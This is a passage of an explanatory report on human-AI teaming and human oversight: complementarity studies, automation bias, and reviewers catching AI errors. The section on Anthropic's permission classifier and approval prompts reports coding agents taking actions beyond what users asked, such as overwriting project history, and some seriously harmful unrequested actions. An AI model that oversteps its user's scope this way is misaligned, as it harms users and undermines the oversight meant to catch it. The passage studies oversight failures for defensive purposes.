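Vaccaro and colleagues describe an experiment that used the same type of interface and an equally accurate AI on different tasks. In detecting fake hotel reviews, the AI alone was right 73% of the time, people alone 55% and pairs 69%. In classifying birds, the AI was also right 73% of the time, people 81% and pairs 90%. Choosing between the partners by coin toss would have given 64% on reviews and 77% on birds, so the pairs used some information about who was right. On reviews, that information was not enough to make them as accurate as the AI alone.

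Their explanation is that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust themselves. Another possibility is that the result depends on who makes the final decision. Humans did so in more than 95% of the systems, so when the AI was stronger, the weaker partner was usually in charge. The data can't separate these explanations because very few experiments let the AI make the final decision. Only three experiments assigned some parts of the work to the human and others to the AI in advance. Their average g was 0.22, but the interval ran from −0.42 to 0.87.

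Two popular remedies made no significant difference on average: showing people the AI's confidence, and explaining its answers.

These results describe older AI systems. A newer model is more likely to be the stronger partner, so more pairs may fall into the group that did worse than the AI alone. This is an inference, and better models may also be easier to work with. Vaccaro and colleagues also excluded any task that the human or the AI could not do alone. That leaves out teams such as the *Overcooked* players who could each reach only part of the kitchen, where comparing the pair with each partner alone makes little sense.

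### Did the experiments give people a chance to learn?

A person can learn when to trust an AI only by finding out when it was right. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) re-examined the same 74 studies and found that most didn't tell participants this. A typical study had one session of about 30 cases, with no practice and no correct answers shown afterwards. Only 10 studies had conditions that gave participants the right answer after each case.

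Pairs did somewhat better with feedback than without it. Compared with the better partner working alone, their effect size (g) was 0.12 with feedback and −0.17 without it. The estimated difference was 0.34, with a 95% interval from −0.01 to 0.69. The data were only about 2.4 times as likely if feedback mattered as if it did not, which most statisticians would call weak evidence.

The result was clearer when the AI also explained its answers. In those cases, g was −0.31 without feedback and 0.30 with it, although the second estimate rests on 24 results and its interval includes zero. Berger and colleagues suggest that an explanation helps mainly when people can check whether it led to a correct answer. This could be why explanations made no difference overall in the original meta-analysis, where 148 of the 172 results with explanations came without feedback.

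None of the studies randomly assigned participants to receive feedback or not, so something else about the 10 studies may explain their better results. Berger and colleagues acknowledge this and call for experiments that vary feedback directly. In three studies with data on individual cases, they also found that participants learned to follow a better AI if they had informative signals about it. Learning this brings a pair up to the AI's level, but to outperform the AI, people must also learn where it is weak.

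Some jobs supply feedback as a matter of course. A warehouse manager, for example, finds out within weeks whether an order was too large.

### A pair that beat both partners

People who manage stock make repeated decisions, get feedback on them and see information that a formula may miss. In *AI Agents for Inventory Control*, Baek, Fu and colleagues (2026) had 69 volunteers in a classroom play an ordering game based on sales data from the fashion retailer H&M. In each period, players chose how much of a product to order, earned money on each sale and paid to store what was left.

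Participants played up to three games, each with a different kind of help. In one, a standard ordering formula recommended a quantity and the player decided how much to order. In another, a language model received the formula's recommendation and gave its own, with reasons, before the player decided. In the third, the language model placed the orders and the player could give it advice every four periods.

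The score is profit as a share of the revenue from meeting all demand with no stock left over. A perfect score of 1 is usually unattainable.

| Who decided, after Baek and colleagues | Average score |
|---|---|
| Formula alone | 0.376 |
| Human, advised by the formula | 0.466 |
| Language model, advised by the formula | 0.482 |
| Language model, with occasional human guidance | 0.464 |
| Human, advised by the formula and the language model | 0.534 |

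The human with both kinds of advice scored about 10% above the best alternative that did not combine a human with a language model. Baek and colleagues preregistered their hypotheses, and the gain was very unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.0001).

The "human alone" in this comparison still had the formula's advice, so the experiment did not test an unaided human. It measures what a language model adds to a person who already has ordinary planning software, and what a person adds to a language model with the same software.

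The average also hides differences between the three games. For each game, Baek and colleagues estimated how much individuals gained over the better of their own unassisted score and the AI's. The estimate was clearly positive in one game (0.048), slightly negative in another (−0.012) and uncertain in the third (0.022, with an interval from −0.034 to 0.074).

Baek and colleagues then estimated how many people benefited at all from the language model. Nobody played the same game both with and without it, so they compared the two groups' scores. Suppose 70% of baseline scores fall below some level but only 10% of the pairs' scores do. Then at least 60% of people must have risen above that level with the AI's help. Using the level with the largest gap, they calculated that at least 60%, 30% and 36% of people benefited in the three games. But each group had only about 20 players per game, and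 with groups that small, the largest gap is usually above zero by chance even if the AI made no difference. The 60% is still fairly convincing, but the other two figures deserve less weight.

Players improved on the language model by noticing sudden changes in demand, anticipating the fashion seasons and spotting orders that had never arrived. Baek and colleagues note that language models beat the formula through the same kind of reasoning. The pair gained because the human and the model made different mistakes in that reasoning, and a better model might leave the human fewer mistakes to correct. Baek and colleagues' main results without people come from Gemini 3 Flash, one of Google's faster and smaller models.

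How the partners worked together also mattered. When people could only give advice every four periods, the pair scored no better than the language model alone. Giving occasional advice is closer to how many people now supervise agents than approving each order is.

### When the "AI" was a human expert

Joint action depends on how partners adjust to each other, so a skilled partner does not guarantee a good team. *Perception of an AI Teammate in an Embodied Control Task* (Qin, Lee and Sajda, 2025) tested teams of three who steered a spacecraft through rings in virtual reality. One member controlled left and right, another up and down, and the third the speed, and each had a different view.

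Ten teams had three newcomers to the task. In another 12 teams, two newcomers worked with "Alice", whom the researchers introduced as an advanced AI. Alice was really an experimenter with expert knowledge of the task, speaking through a voice changer. The teams with Alice passed significantly fewer rings. They did about as well as the all-newcomer teams on the largest rings but worse on the smaller ones.

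Participants with Alice talked less and pressed their controls more often, although Alice pressed hers about as often as the human speed pilots in the other teams. Over three sessions they came to trust Alice more, but their teams still did worse, so rising trust is a poor sign that coordination has improved.

The experiment doesn't establish that believing a partner is an AI makes people coordinate badly, because the teams with Alice also differed from the all-human teams in other ways. Alice used a monitor and keyboard, while the other players wore headsets and held controllers. The same expert played Alice every time, and the researchers ran the all-human teams in an earlier phase. Neither the altered voice nor the reduced conversation can fully explain the gap, because it remained in trials where nobody could speak. A cleaner test would keep the expert and the equipment the same and tell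 half the teams that Alice was human.

No AI took part in the study by Qin and colleagues, although they partly blame the AI's limited ability to adapt. They do show that a team of three newcomers can outperform a team of two newcomers and an expert. The difference came from how the team members worked together, so measuring each member alone would have missed it.

### Chess as a changing baseline

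For a while, a human with a computer probably did beat a computer alone at chess. People often cite chess as proof that the pair is stronger, though the evidence was always thin.

IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. The following year, Kasparov played Veselin Topalov in a match where both could consult a computer. They drew 3–3. A month earlier, Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 in a match without computers. This suggests that computers narrowed the gap between the two men, but six games is a small sample, and no computer played alone.

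Better evidence came from a 2005 online tournament that allowed any combination of people and machines. Two American amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, won with three ordinary computers against a field that included grandmasters who also used computers. Kasparov later wrote that even the chess supercomputer Hydra was no match for a strong player with a weak laptop. Cramton and Stephen were much weaker players than their software, so a weaker partner can sometimes help, contrary to the average result in Vaccaro and colleagues' data. But this was one event with unequal hardware, and the winners' computers did not also compete on their own for comparison.

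Chess programs then improved a lot. Computer rating lists now rate the best programs above 3,500, while the highest rating any human has reached is 2,882. The scales are not strictly comparable, because the programs mostly play each other. In top-level correspondence chess, where players may consult programs for days, most games end in draws.

The draws do not prove that the human now adds nothing, though many people conclude this and it is plausible. If both sides play almost perfectly, a small human contribution would rarely change a result. A proper test would compare the same program on the same hardware with and without a human, over a great many games.

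The human contribution in chess was temporary, because it depended on things that the programs of 2005 did badly and later programs did well.

### The baseline in late 2026

The same may be happening in medicine. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) reports that its diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, correctly diagnosed 83% of very hard cases, compared with 36% for general physicians with reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and physicians 47%.

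*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025) introduced a test that turns 304 hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into simulated consultations. The doctor or AI chooses which questions to ask, which tests to order and when to settle on a diagnosis. A language model with access to the case file supplies the answers.

With these scores, an ordinary reviewer would have little room to improve on the AI's answers. If the physicians' correct answers were independent of the AI's, only the physician would be right in about 6% of the hard cases (0.36 × 0.17), and only the AI would be right in about 53% (0.83 × 0.64). To beat the AI, the pair would have to be almost nine times as likely to choose the physician's answer when only the physician was right as when only the AI was right. The averages don't show how often physicians were actually right on the cases the AI missed.

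The human baseline depends on who the humans are and what they can use. Physicians without reference materials diagnosed only 22% of cases correctly, but specialists or teams normally handle such cases, according to the Korean news report *"의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개* (박, 2026). The report adds that Microsoft has started a study with real patients in Boston. The AI baseline depends on the underlying model. Stronger models accounted for much of the improvement, according to *Microsoft каже, що їхній штучний інтелект перевершує діагностику лікарів у складних випадках* (Сизов, 2026), so the next model could change the comparison again.

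Models that score well on hard cases can still be unreliable on easy ones. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people can answer, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four close variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but their probability of getting all four variants right on four tries each (16 correct answers out of 16) averaged only 86%.

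Small differences on a single try became large ones under this rule. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 97.8% on single tries and 92.4% on the test of 16, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 91.2% and 63.0%. If Astra's errors had been random, it would have scored only about 70% on the test of 16. It did better because its mistakes were concentrated in a few questions that it got wrong nearly every time.

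The result does not show that people are more reliable, and nobody asked them to answer 16 times. Human testers answered 90.8% of the original questions correctly, a lower score than the best models achieved across all the variants, even though Kelly and colleagues had already removed questions that fewer than three of four testers solved. The questions are also unrepresentative of daily use, because Kelly and colleagues selected ones that at least one earlier model had failed.

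People did best on questions about images and worse on arithmetic and logic, while the models did the reverse. Questions that all four testers got right were no easier for the models than questions that one tester missed. These differences give a pair room to outperform either member alone, and sending the visual checks to the person could achieve some of that improvement.

Learning where a model fails within a category would be harder. When one of the 12 best models failed on a group of four question variants, it usually failed on only one of them. A user who has watched a model count objects correctly in three similar pictures has learned little about the fourth. This limits the value of the feedback that Berger and colleagues recommend, because feedback helps only when errors follow a pattern that a person can see.

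### Why average accuracy does not settle robustness

A human-AI pair can be more accurate on average than either partner alone and still be fragile. Suppose a pair handles 9,000 routine cases and 1,000 unusual ones, and it is 2 percentage points more accurate than the better partner on the routine cases but 10 points less accurate on the unusual ones. It gains 180 correct answers and loses 100, so its overall accuracy is 0.8 points higher, even though it does much worse on the cases where people most need help.

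Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026) point out in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* that complementarity is a relative measure, so two poor partners can achieve it by being slightly less bad together. It also describes past cases whose answers are known, so a doctor can't use it to decide whom to believe about the next patient. It may disappear when the AI is updated or the kinds of cases change. Ferrario and colleagues add that the usual measure ignores time and effort, so a tiny gain that takes hours of human attention counts the same as a large, effortless one.

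In Baek and colleagues' inventory tests without people, the ordering formula's average score hid a weakness. The formula averaged 0.445 over 1,320 simulated situations, but it scored only 0.154 when delivery times varied and some orders never arrived, because it kept counting the lost orders as stock on the way. The language model with the formula's advice scored 0.385 in those situations. The formula was excellent when demand was steady and its assumptions held, so a company that tested it only under those conditions would have missed the weakness.

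Baek and colleagues also counted any overall loss as zero, to stop a few extreme results from dominating the average. This is sensible for comparing typical performance, but it means a ruinous loss scores the same as breaking even. A company therefore cannot judge from the 10% gain whether adding a person makes disaster less likely.

A lower average for human-AI pairs does not prove that the person makes the system less robust. Vaccaro and colleagues pooled scores such as accuracy and quality, which seldom measure how much harm each error would do.

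A test of robustness would expose the human, the AI and the pair to the same faults and report the worst results as well as the average. The third inventory game did part of this by making some orders disappear. Players noticed and ordered more than the language model recommended, but there were too few players to establish that the pair did better than the stronger partner in that game.

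## Does the human partner catch the AI's mistakes?

To catch an AI's mistake, a reviewer has to look at the output properly, have the information to judge it, recognise that it is wrong, and trust their own judgement enough to reject it. A reviewer who completes each of these four steps 80% of the time will catch only 41% of mistakes (0.8⁴). In the earlier example of an AI with a 5% error rate, a reviewer had to catch 38% of mistakes just to break even.

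### How review fails

People find it hard to keep checking for errors that are rare. Suppose a developer answers 200 permission prompts a day and one in 1,000 is dangerous. The developer meets a dangerous prompt about once every five working days, after approving nearly a thousand harmless ones. Until then, approving without reading has caused no harm, and the dangerous prompt looks much like the rest.

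Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, explain the effect on attention using psychology's distinction between fast, habitual thinking and slow, deliberate thinking. Routine approvals encourage fast thinking, and people do not easily switch to slow thinking in the middle of a task. Users are also trying to get their own work done while supervising the agent that is doing it.

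A reviewer who looks carefully may still defer to the machine, a tendency called automation bias that psychologists first described in aviation. It can lead people to follow a wrong recommendation, or to overlook a problem because the machine did not flag it. Fewer requests should reduce approval fatigue, which is a failure to look, but may not reduce automation bias, which also affects people who are paying attention.

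*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that shows how large the bias can be. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms alongside ratings that they believed came from an AI. The first 10 ratings were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the rating was right, radiologists at every level of experience rated about 80% of the images correctly. When it was wrong, inexperienced radiologists rated 19.8% correctly, moderately experienced ones 24.8% and very experienced ones 45.5%. Few hospitals would use an AI that is wrong on 30% of cases, so the effect may be a different size in practice.

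Fluent explanations can make people more likely to accept an AI's mistakes. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes a study in which a language model's explanations improved laypeople's diagnostic accuracy by about 13% when the AI was right and reduced it by about 21% when it was wrong. Physicians' accuracy held steady even when the AI gave a convincing reason for bad advice, a better result than the radiologists', but the evidence on physicians is mixed. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, physicians seemed to rely too much on wrong suggestions, though the comparison was inconclusive.

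People reviewing an agent's work often lack the information to judge it. An agent produces reasoning, plans, tool calls and results faster than anyone can read them, so people use shortcuts. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. These shortcuts fail when the agent departs from its plan or the tests miss a fault.

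### When AI help hides AI errors

An October 2026 study by Shi and colleagues suggests that giving reviewers an AI assistant can make them worse at the most important part of their job. The researchers asked 416 people recruited online to answer 3,957 questions about AI safety, such as whether a robot's plan was dangerous or whether a chatbot was lying. Some people worked alone and others had help from an AI model. Three people answered each question in each condition, and their most common answer counted as the group's answer.

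Anthropic's Sonnet model got about 35% of the questions wrong. Without help, the committees answered more than a third of those correctly, or 12.7% of all questions, so people had a lot of room to improve on the model.

Shi and colleagues then tried two kinds of help. In one, Sonnet suggested up to three answers with reasons, in random order. In the other, Google's Gemini split the question into parts, filled in the answers it was confident about, and left the rest to the person.

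| Kind of help, after Shi and colleagues | Human accuracy where the AI was wrong | Change where the AI was right | Human accuracy overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suggested answers (Sonnet) | 36.7% → 20.6% | +7.3 points | 62.5% → 61.7% |
| Question split into parts (Gemini) | 36.2% → 21.8% | +11.5 points | 62.5% → 64.5% |

With Sonnet's suggestions, the committees' overall accuracy hardly changed because gains and losses nearly cancelled out. The committees got about 190 more questions right among those that Sonnet answers correctly by itself, and about 220 fewer among those it gets wrong. Someone who already has Sonnet's answers gains little from the extra 190, but loses corrections that only the humans could have supplied.

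People were often drawn to the same wrong answer as the model. When Sonnet's top-ranked answer to a question about lying chatbots was wrong but another of its suggestions was right, people who chose from the list picked the right one only 11% of the time. Choosing at random would have done so at least 33% of the time. People could not see Sonnet's ranking, so they were not simply deferring to it. The other kind of help left people little to do. On a set of questions about different cultures, Gemini filled in 96% of the parts itself.

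The comparison is observational. Shi and colleagues collected the conditions in separate studies, and their records do not confirm that they assigned people at random. They also tested each kind of help with only one model. On two of the eight datasets, the assistants could not search the web but the models in the comparison could, so some of the advice was probably worse than the model's own answer.

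Some results come from very few people. Unaided committees recognised 89.7% of the dangerous robot plans, compared with 81.2% and 84.9% for committees that had help, but only 11 people gave all the unaided answers on that dataset. Two or three careful people could account for the difference.

Other features of the study probably make human review look more effective than it usually is. The study used committees of three, which usually do better than one person, while most agents have one user. Shi and colleagues also chose tasks on which a test model scored below 70%, so the raters encountered AI errors far more often than most users do.

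The predecessor, *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, May 2026), found a milder result using 1,886 questions and a smaller OpenAI model, GPT-5-mini. Unaided people were right and the model wrong on 8.9% of the questions. When people saw the model's two most likely answers, their accuracy rose by 17.4 percentage points on questions the model had answered correctly. On questions the model had got wrong, their accuracy rose by 5.3 points, which was not statistically significant.

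Help did not improve error-catching in May, and in October it was associated with a sharp decline. One possible reason for the difference is that Xu and colleagues offered help only on questions where the model had low confidence, while Shi and colleagues offered it on all questions. People may be especially likely to adopt an error when the model makes it confidently. The studies also differed in their models and questions, so this is only a guess.

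In May, splitting questions into parts helped with factual questions but not with questions about deception. If the question was whether a chatbot was acting suspiciously in a conversation about gardening, the model produced subtasks about gardening, none of which required anyone to consider the chatbot's behaviour.

Both teams also tried to avoid the problem by collecting human and AI answers separately and using a rule to choose between them. Perfect choices would have raised accuracy in the October study from Sonnet's 65.3% to 78.0%, but even the best rules did slightly worse on average than the better single source. Xu and colleagues gained 0.4 points, or about four more correct answers among 952 test questions, but their study was far too small to distinguish that gain from zero.

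The rules failed because confidence doesn't predict well enough who is right. Between a question Sonnet answered correctly and one it got wrong, its stated confidence was higher on the correct one 73% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. On the deception tasks in the May study, the model's confidence was no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones.

### Forty heart sounds

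*Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026) tested whether physicians would notice when an AI that had worked well began to fail. Forty-eight participants classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal, in four blocks of ten. They had read that the AI was 96% accurate, but its classifications were correct 90% of the time in the first block, then 60%, 50% and finally 0%. In the last block, the researchers also paired each recording with the visual display of a different one, as an extra sign that the system had failed.

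Participants' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. In the first block, they did worse than the AI would have done alone. In the other three blocks, they did better than the AI but worse than physicians who had not yet seen its verdict. Every AI verdict in the last block was wrong, so 58% accuracy there means that participants rejected 58% of the AI's errors. That is high compared with the safety tasks, but they would have done better without the AI.

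Half of the participants had to record their own judgement before they saw the AI's, but this did not help. Researchers often recommend the practice because it should make people think about the case and give them something to compare with the AI's answer. In the last block, participants who judged first were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's verdict first. With 24 people in each group, that difference is not statistically significant in a simple test, so it does not establish that judging first is harmful.

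The accuracy of the physicians' first judgements did not fall significantly across the four blocks, so neither harder recordings nor the mismatched displays can explain the decline. The errors arose because physicians often had the right answer at first but gave it up when the AI disagreed.

Only six of the 48 reported the AI's decline without prompting, and only 18 did when the researchers asked whether anything had changed. A simple calculation suggests why the decline was hard to see. Suppose a physician is right 75% of the time and makes errors independently of the AI. The physician would disagree with the AI on about three cases in ten when it is 90% accurate, and on five in ten when it is only 50% accurate. Over ten cases, a difference that small could easily be chance. Even a physician who notices it cannot tell from disagreement alone who is wrong.

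Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that participants doubted themselves before they doubted the AI. Among those who judged first, confidence in their initial diagnoses had dropped by the third block, while trust in the AI had not clearly dropped until the fourth. But confidence and trust fell by similar amounts over the whole experiment.

Eighteen of the participants described as physicians were final-year medical students and only 11 were experienced doctors, although experience did not change the results. The participants also had no patient to examine and little medical history to consult. Hospital doctors would have more evidence to help them spot a wrong verdict, but less time and more distractions.

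### One dangerous command

The largest test of people approving an agent's actions comes from Anthropic, which used it to justify replacing approval prompts with a classifier. The company hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for what they thought was a coding study. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The dangerous command never ran. Testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour.

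Testers blocked 13.6% of the dangerous commands and the classifier blocked 89%. Anthropic also gives the number of commands that only one of them blocked, so readers can work out how many both blocked and how many neither blocked.

| Dangerous commands, after Anthropic | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester allowed | 800 | 110 | 910 |
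| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Testers stopped six of the 116 commands that the classifier allowed, or about 5%. As a second check behind the classifier, they would have added even less than their overall catch rate suggests, because they mostly caught the same commands as the classifier.

The testers caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Some of this drop may be because people who click quickly also reach their fiftieth prompt sooner. But fatigue within a session cannot be the main reason for the low overall rate, and shorter sessions alone would not have fixed it, because even testers who had just started approved about 83% of the dangerous commands.

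A classifier that blocked everything would catch every dangerous command, so the rate of false blocks matters too. Anthropic doesn't give that rate for this test. In an earlier engineering post, it reported that the classifier blocked 0.4% of harmless actions in a sample of 10,000 from its employees' work. At that rate, a developer whose agent takes 250 actions a day would see about one false block daily, and the agent usually tries another way. Users reject about 3% of permission prompts in normal use, and some of those rejections may be correct, so their false-block rate can't be much higher than 3%.

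The earlier post also reports a less favorable result for the classifier, which allowed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. Some of these cases were in the sample because an employee had refused the action, so attentive people do catch actions the classifier would allow. Anthropic acknowledges that the classifier is arguably a step backwards for someone who reviews every action carefully.

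In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the action as dangerous but wrongly classed it as something the user had agreed to. For example, it might treat a request to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) as permission to overwrite the project's history. Only the user knows what they meant. The August test could not measure how much this knowledge helps users catch such mistakes, because its testers were not working on their own projects and so had less of it. They also had nothing of their own to lose, and may well have been less careful than a developer whose database is at risk.

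Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. Among those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with the classifier. This supports the test result. However, users had chosen which mode to use, another AI model graded the harm, and flagged sessions are not typical, so the difference may not be entirely due to the classifier.

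### What approvals and interruptions reveal

Users of Claude Code approve 97% of individual permission prompts. This high rate is weak evidence that many people click by reflex, though Anthropic suggests that interpretation and it may be correct. If one command in 1,000 is dangerous, a reviewer who refuses every dangerous command and nothing else will approve 99.9% of commands. Only a test with commands known to be dangerous can show whether users are judging the commands well or approving them out of habit.

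The approval rate also leaves out prompts that people have turned off. By June 2026, almost half of active users of the command-line version had written a rule to allow some commands automatically, and nearly all of those rules were broad enough to let the agent run almost any code. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off entirely.

People treat whole plans differently and reject 39% of them. A plan describes in ordinary language what the agent intends to do, and the user sees it before the agent starts work, when changing course is easy. The high rejection rate shows that people read plans and have opinions about them, but not that they catch dangerous steps, since someone may reject a safe plan because they prefer another approach.

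Experience changes how people supervise AI agents. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), newer users let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% for users with around 750 sessions. The experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns (a turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops), compared with 5% for people who had completed around ten sessions. Anthropic concludes that experienced users still oversee the agent, but by watching and intervening rather than approving each step.

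This is encouraging, but users do not always interrupt because they have caught a mistake. In about 32% of interruptions, the user supplied missing technical context or a correction, while 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. A turn without approval prompts may also contain more work, which would give the user more to interrupt. People who reach 750 sessions found the tool worth keeping, so they may have differed from other users at the start. The data do not show how many harmful actions the experienced users missed.

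### Does oversight wear down the overseer?

Mitchell and colleagues argue that today's agents erode the abilities that their human supervisors need. First, they extend Bainbridge's point about fading skills to people who delegate their thinking to an agent, and add that newcomers may never learn the work well enough to judge it. Second, poor oversight may change the agent itself. Developers often treat approvals and completed tasks as signs of success, and some train on human feedback. If tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, training on their approvals could produce agents whose plans are easier to skim and harder to question.

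The evidence for the first claim is stronger than for the second. Schlicker and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues of colonoscopies at several centres. After doctors began using AI to spot growths, they found fewer precancerous ones in examinations without it. The study was observational, so changes in patients or workload could explain part of the decline. *AI in medicine* (2026), a scoping review of deskilling among physicians, warns that performance may drop when the AI is removed and that new ways of working can leave trainees with less hands-on practice.

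The mammography results suggest that lost skill could go unnoticed for a long time. Novices and experts performed almost equally well when the AI was right, and experts did better only when it was wrong. A hospital that tracked its doctors' average accuracy with a good AI might therefore see no change as they became worse at catching the AI's errors. This is an inference, because the experiment compared different people at one time and nobody in it lost skill.

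None of this establishes that overseeing an agent harms the overseer. The colonoscopy study measured how well doctors do the task themselves, not how well they review an AI. Much of the other evidence Mitchell and colleagues cite comes from people who used AI to write or think for them, or from developers' own accounts of boredom and lost focus. Mitchell and colleagues describe the feedback loop through training only as a possibility. To settle the question, researchers would have to plant errors in agents' work over several months and track whether the human supervisors keep catching them.

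Critics might reply that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues answer that a search engine returns a page for the user to judge, while an agent asks the user to authorise actions within a plan already under way. They also doubt that people can adapt as fast as agents change. The interruption data partly support the critics, because experienced users do seem to develop their own way of supervising.

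Mitchell and colleagues agree with Anthropic that constantly approving things tires people out, but they treat automated checks as a supplement. They want developers and employers to redesign the job so that the person can do it well.

### Rare review instead of constant approval

People who want to keep a human reviewer can reply that most of this evidence concerns a badly designed job. Reviewing one important decision, with time and a clear account of what is at stake, is different from clicking through a hundred prompts. Anthropic takes this view in its study of autonomy, arguing that good oversight means being able to intervene when it matters. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) similarly recommends reserving approval of individual decisions for high-stakes cases and vulnerable people, because reviewers who must approve everything end up rubber-stamping.

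Suppose one action in 1,000 is dangerous, and the user sees only the actions that a classifier flags. With the error rates in Anthropic's earlier post, the classifier would flag about five actions in every 1,000, and roughly one in six of those would be dangerous. A user who sees five requests instead of 1,000 has time to read them and a good reason to do so.

Reducing the number of requests is not enough to ensure that people catch the AI's mistakes. Participants in the heart-sound experiment made only 40 decisions, in a quiet room with the full recording available for each, and still abandoned correct answers. Anthropic's testers missed most of the dangerous commands even at the start of a session. A well-prepared reviewer also needs evidence that does not come from the AI, such as a backup to compare with or a test result they can check, and needs to know when a decision deserves suspicion.

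The experiment with dangerous robot plans comes closest to these conditions. People read complete plans and had only to judge their safety, and unaided committees recognised nearly 90% of the dangerous ones. But they judged many plans in succession and knew what to look for. No experiment covered here planted a dangerous step in a plan for someone's own project after weeks of safe plans.

Rare review also has drawbacks. The user never sees the dangerous actions that the classifier allows, including some they would have recognised as going beyond what they asked for. Someone who reviews only a few decisions a week may also lose their skills, as Bainbridge's operators did.

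## What happens when the only human is unavailable?

Rare human review helps only if the agent can reach the reviewer when it needs to. The person may be absent, like a user who starts a coding agent and goes to bed. They may be present but unconscious, half asleep or looking at a phone. They may give a good answer too late to be useful. Or they may be alert and quick but have more requests than anyone could answer.

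An agent can plan for its supervisor's absence, since working hours are known in advance. Incapacity is harder to notice because a silent supervisor may be unconscious or may be satisfied with the agent's work.

When the human doesn't answer, the agent can wait, stop, continue or hand over to someone else. The safe choice depends mostly on the situation. A coding agent that waits for permission to edit a file only loses time, but one that waits halfway through moving a database may leave a website broken all night. A car can stop, though it may block an ambulance, but an airliner in flight cannot.

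### One pilot instead of two

Autopilots already do most of the flying in cruise, and aircraft makers have asked whether one pilot could sit at the controls for that phase while the other sleeps. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) calls this extended minimum-crew operations. It commissioned research on this and on single-pilot operations, where one pilot flies the whole way. European rules currently require two pilots on any airline flight that uses a jet or an aircraft with more than nine passenger seats.

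In *Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*, Rutten, Zon and Roelen (2025) compared a lone pilot in cruise with today's two-pilot crew. They used interviews, a large survey of pilots, earlier research and experiments in Airbus A320 and A350 simulators. They concluded that equivalent safety "can currently not be demonstrated".

This is a weaker claim than saying one pilot is less safe. Manufacturers had not given the researchers details of the systems that would support a lone pilot, so nobody could estimate how well those systems would work. According to AIN's *EASA pauses its single pilot operations research* (2025), EASA based its conclusion on current cockpits and wants more research and new technology before it recommends a change.

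The second pilot checks the first one's decisions. In one simulator session, a lone pilot dealing with a medical emergency in the cabin made a mistake in choosing a diversion airport. Nobody caught it until the resting pilot came back and they worked through the decision together. Rutten and colleagues expect that software could cross-check some predictable tasks, but not all of them with current technology. Lone pilots would have to check the rest of their work themselves.

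The second pilot also shares the work. In routine cruise, lone pilots in the A320 simulator rated their workload as comfortable or lower. A complex failure in the A350 simulator could make workload high, although crews varied a lot. Lone pilots also needed a working autopilot to complete the recovery. In a medical emergency, pilots who called their colleague back early had less to cope with than those who waited. In a NASA simulator study with the US Federal Aviation Administration, pilots flying alone reported much higher workload and rated safety lower than crews of two, but still overcame every failure.

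Finally, the second pilot notices if the first one becomes ill. In a 1971 simulation of subtle incapacity, colleagues took between 30 seconds and four minutes to notice, with an average of 90 seconds. Rutten and colleagues found no instrument that could detect every form of incapacity, and they doubted that pilots would accept intrusive sensors. If cabin crew checked on a lone pilot every 15 minutes, an incapacity that began at a random moment would go unnoticed for seven and a half minutes on average, five times as long as with a second pilot. They might also miss a pilot who was awake but confused, and many cargo flights have no cabin crew.

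Trains use a "dead-man" device that requires the driver to respond at intervals. A similar device could work in a cockpit, but it would have to avoid false alarms and not interrupt other tasks. In the A320 experiment, 80% of crews reported high fatigue during the single-pilot period, and several pilots thought they had briefly fallen asleep, which such a device would need to detect. There is too little research to tell how much being alone contributes to the fatigue.

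### A spare that takes 35 minutes to start

If the lone pilot passes out, the plan is for the autopilot to keep flying while an alarm wakes a sleeping colleague. The colleague is a standby spare, like the second computer on NIST's space probe, but a person's judgement can stay impaired for up to 35 minutes after waking, an effect called sleep inertia.

The draft procedure therefore keeps the woken pilot away from the controls and from decisions for a fixed time. Most participants in the A350 experiment had difficulty following it, and several called it unrealistic, especially when the person waking up was the captain. Rutten and colleagues expect low compliance in a real emergency, but they warn that people who have just woken overestimate how well they can perform. The crew would have to choose between one alert pilot working alone and two pilots, one of them groggy.

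Some emergencies leave no time for this choice. If a cabin suddenly loses pressure at 35,000 feet, people can act usefully for only about 15 to 30 seconds. In that time the resting pilot would have to wake up, understand what had happened and put on an oxygen mask.

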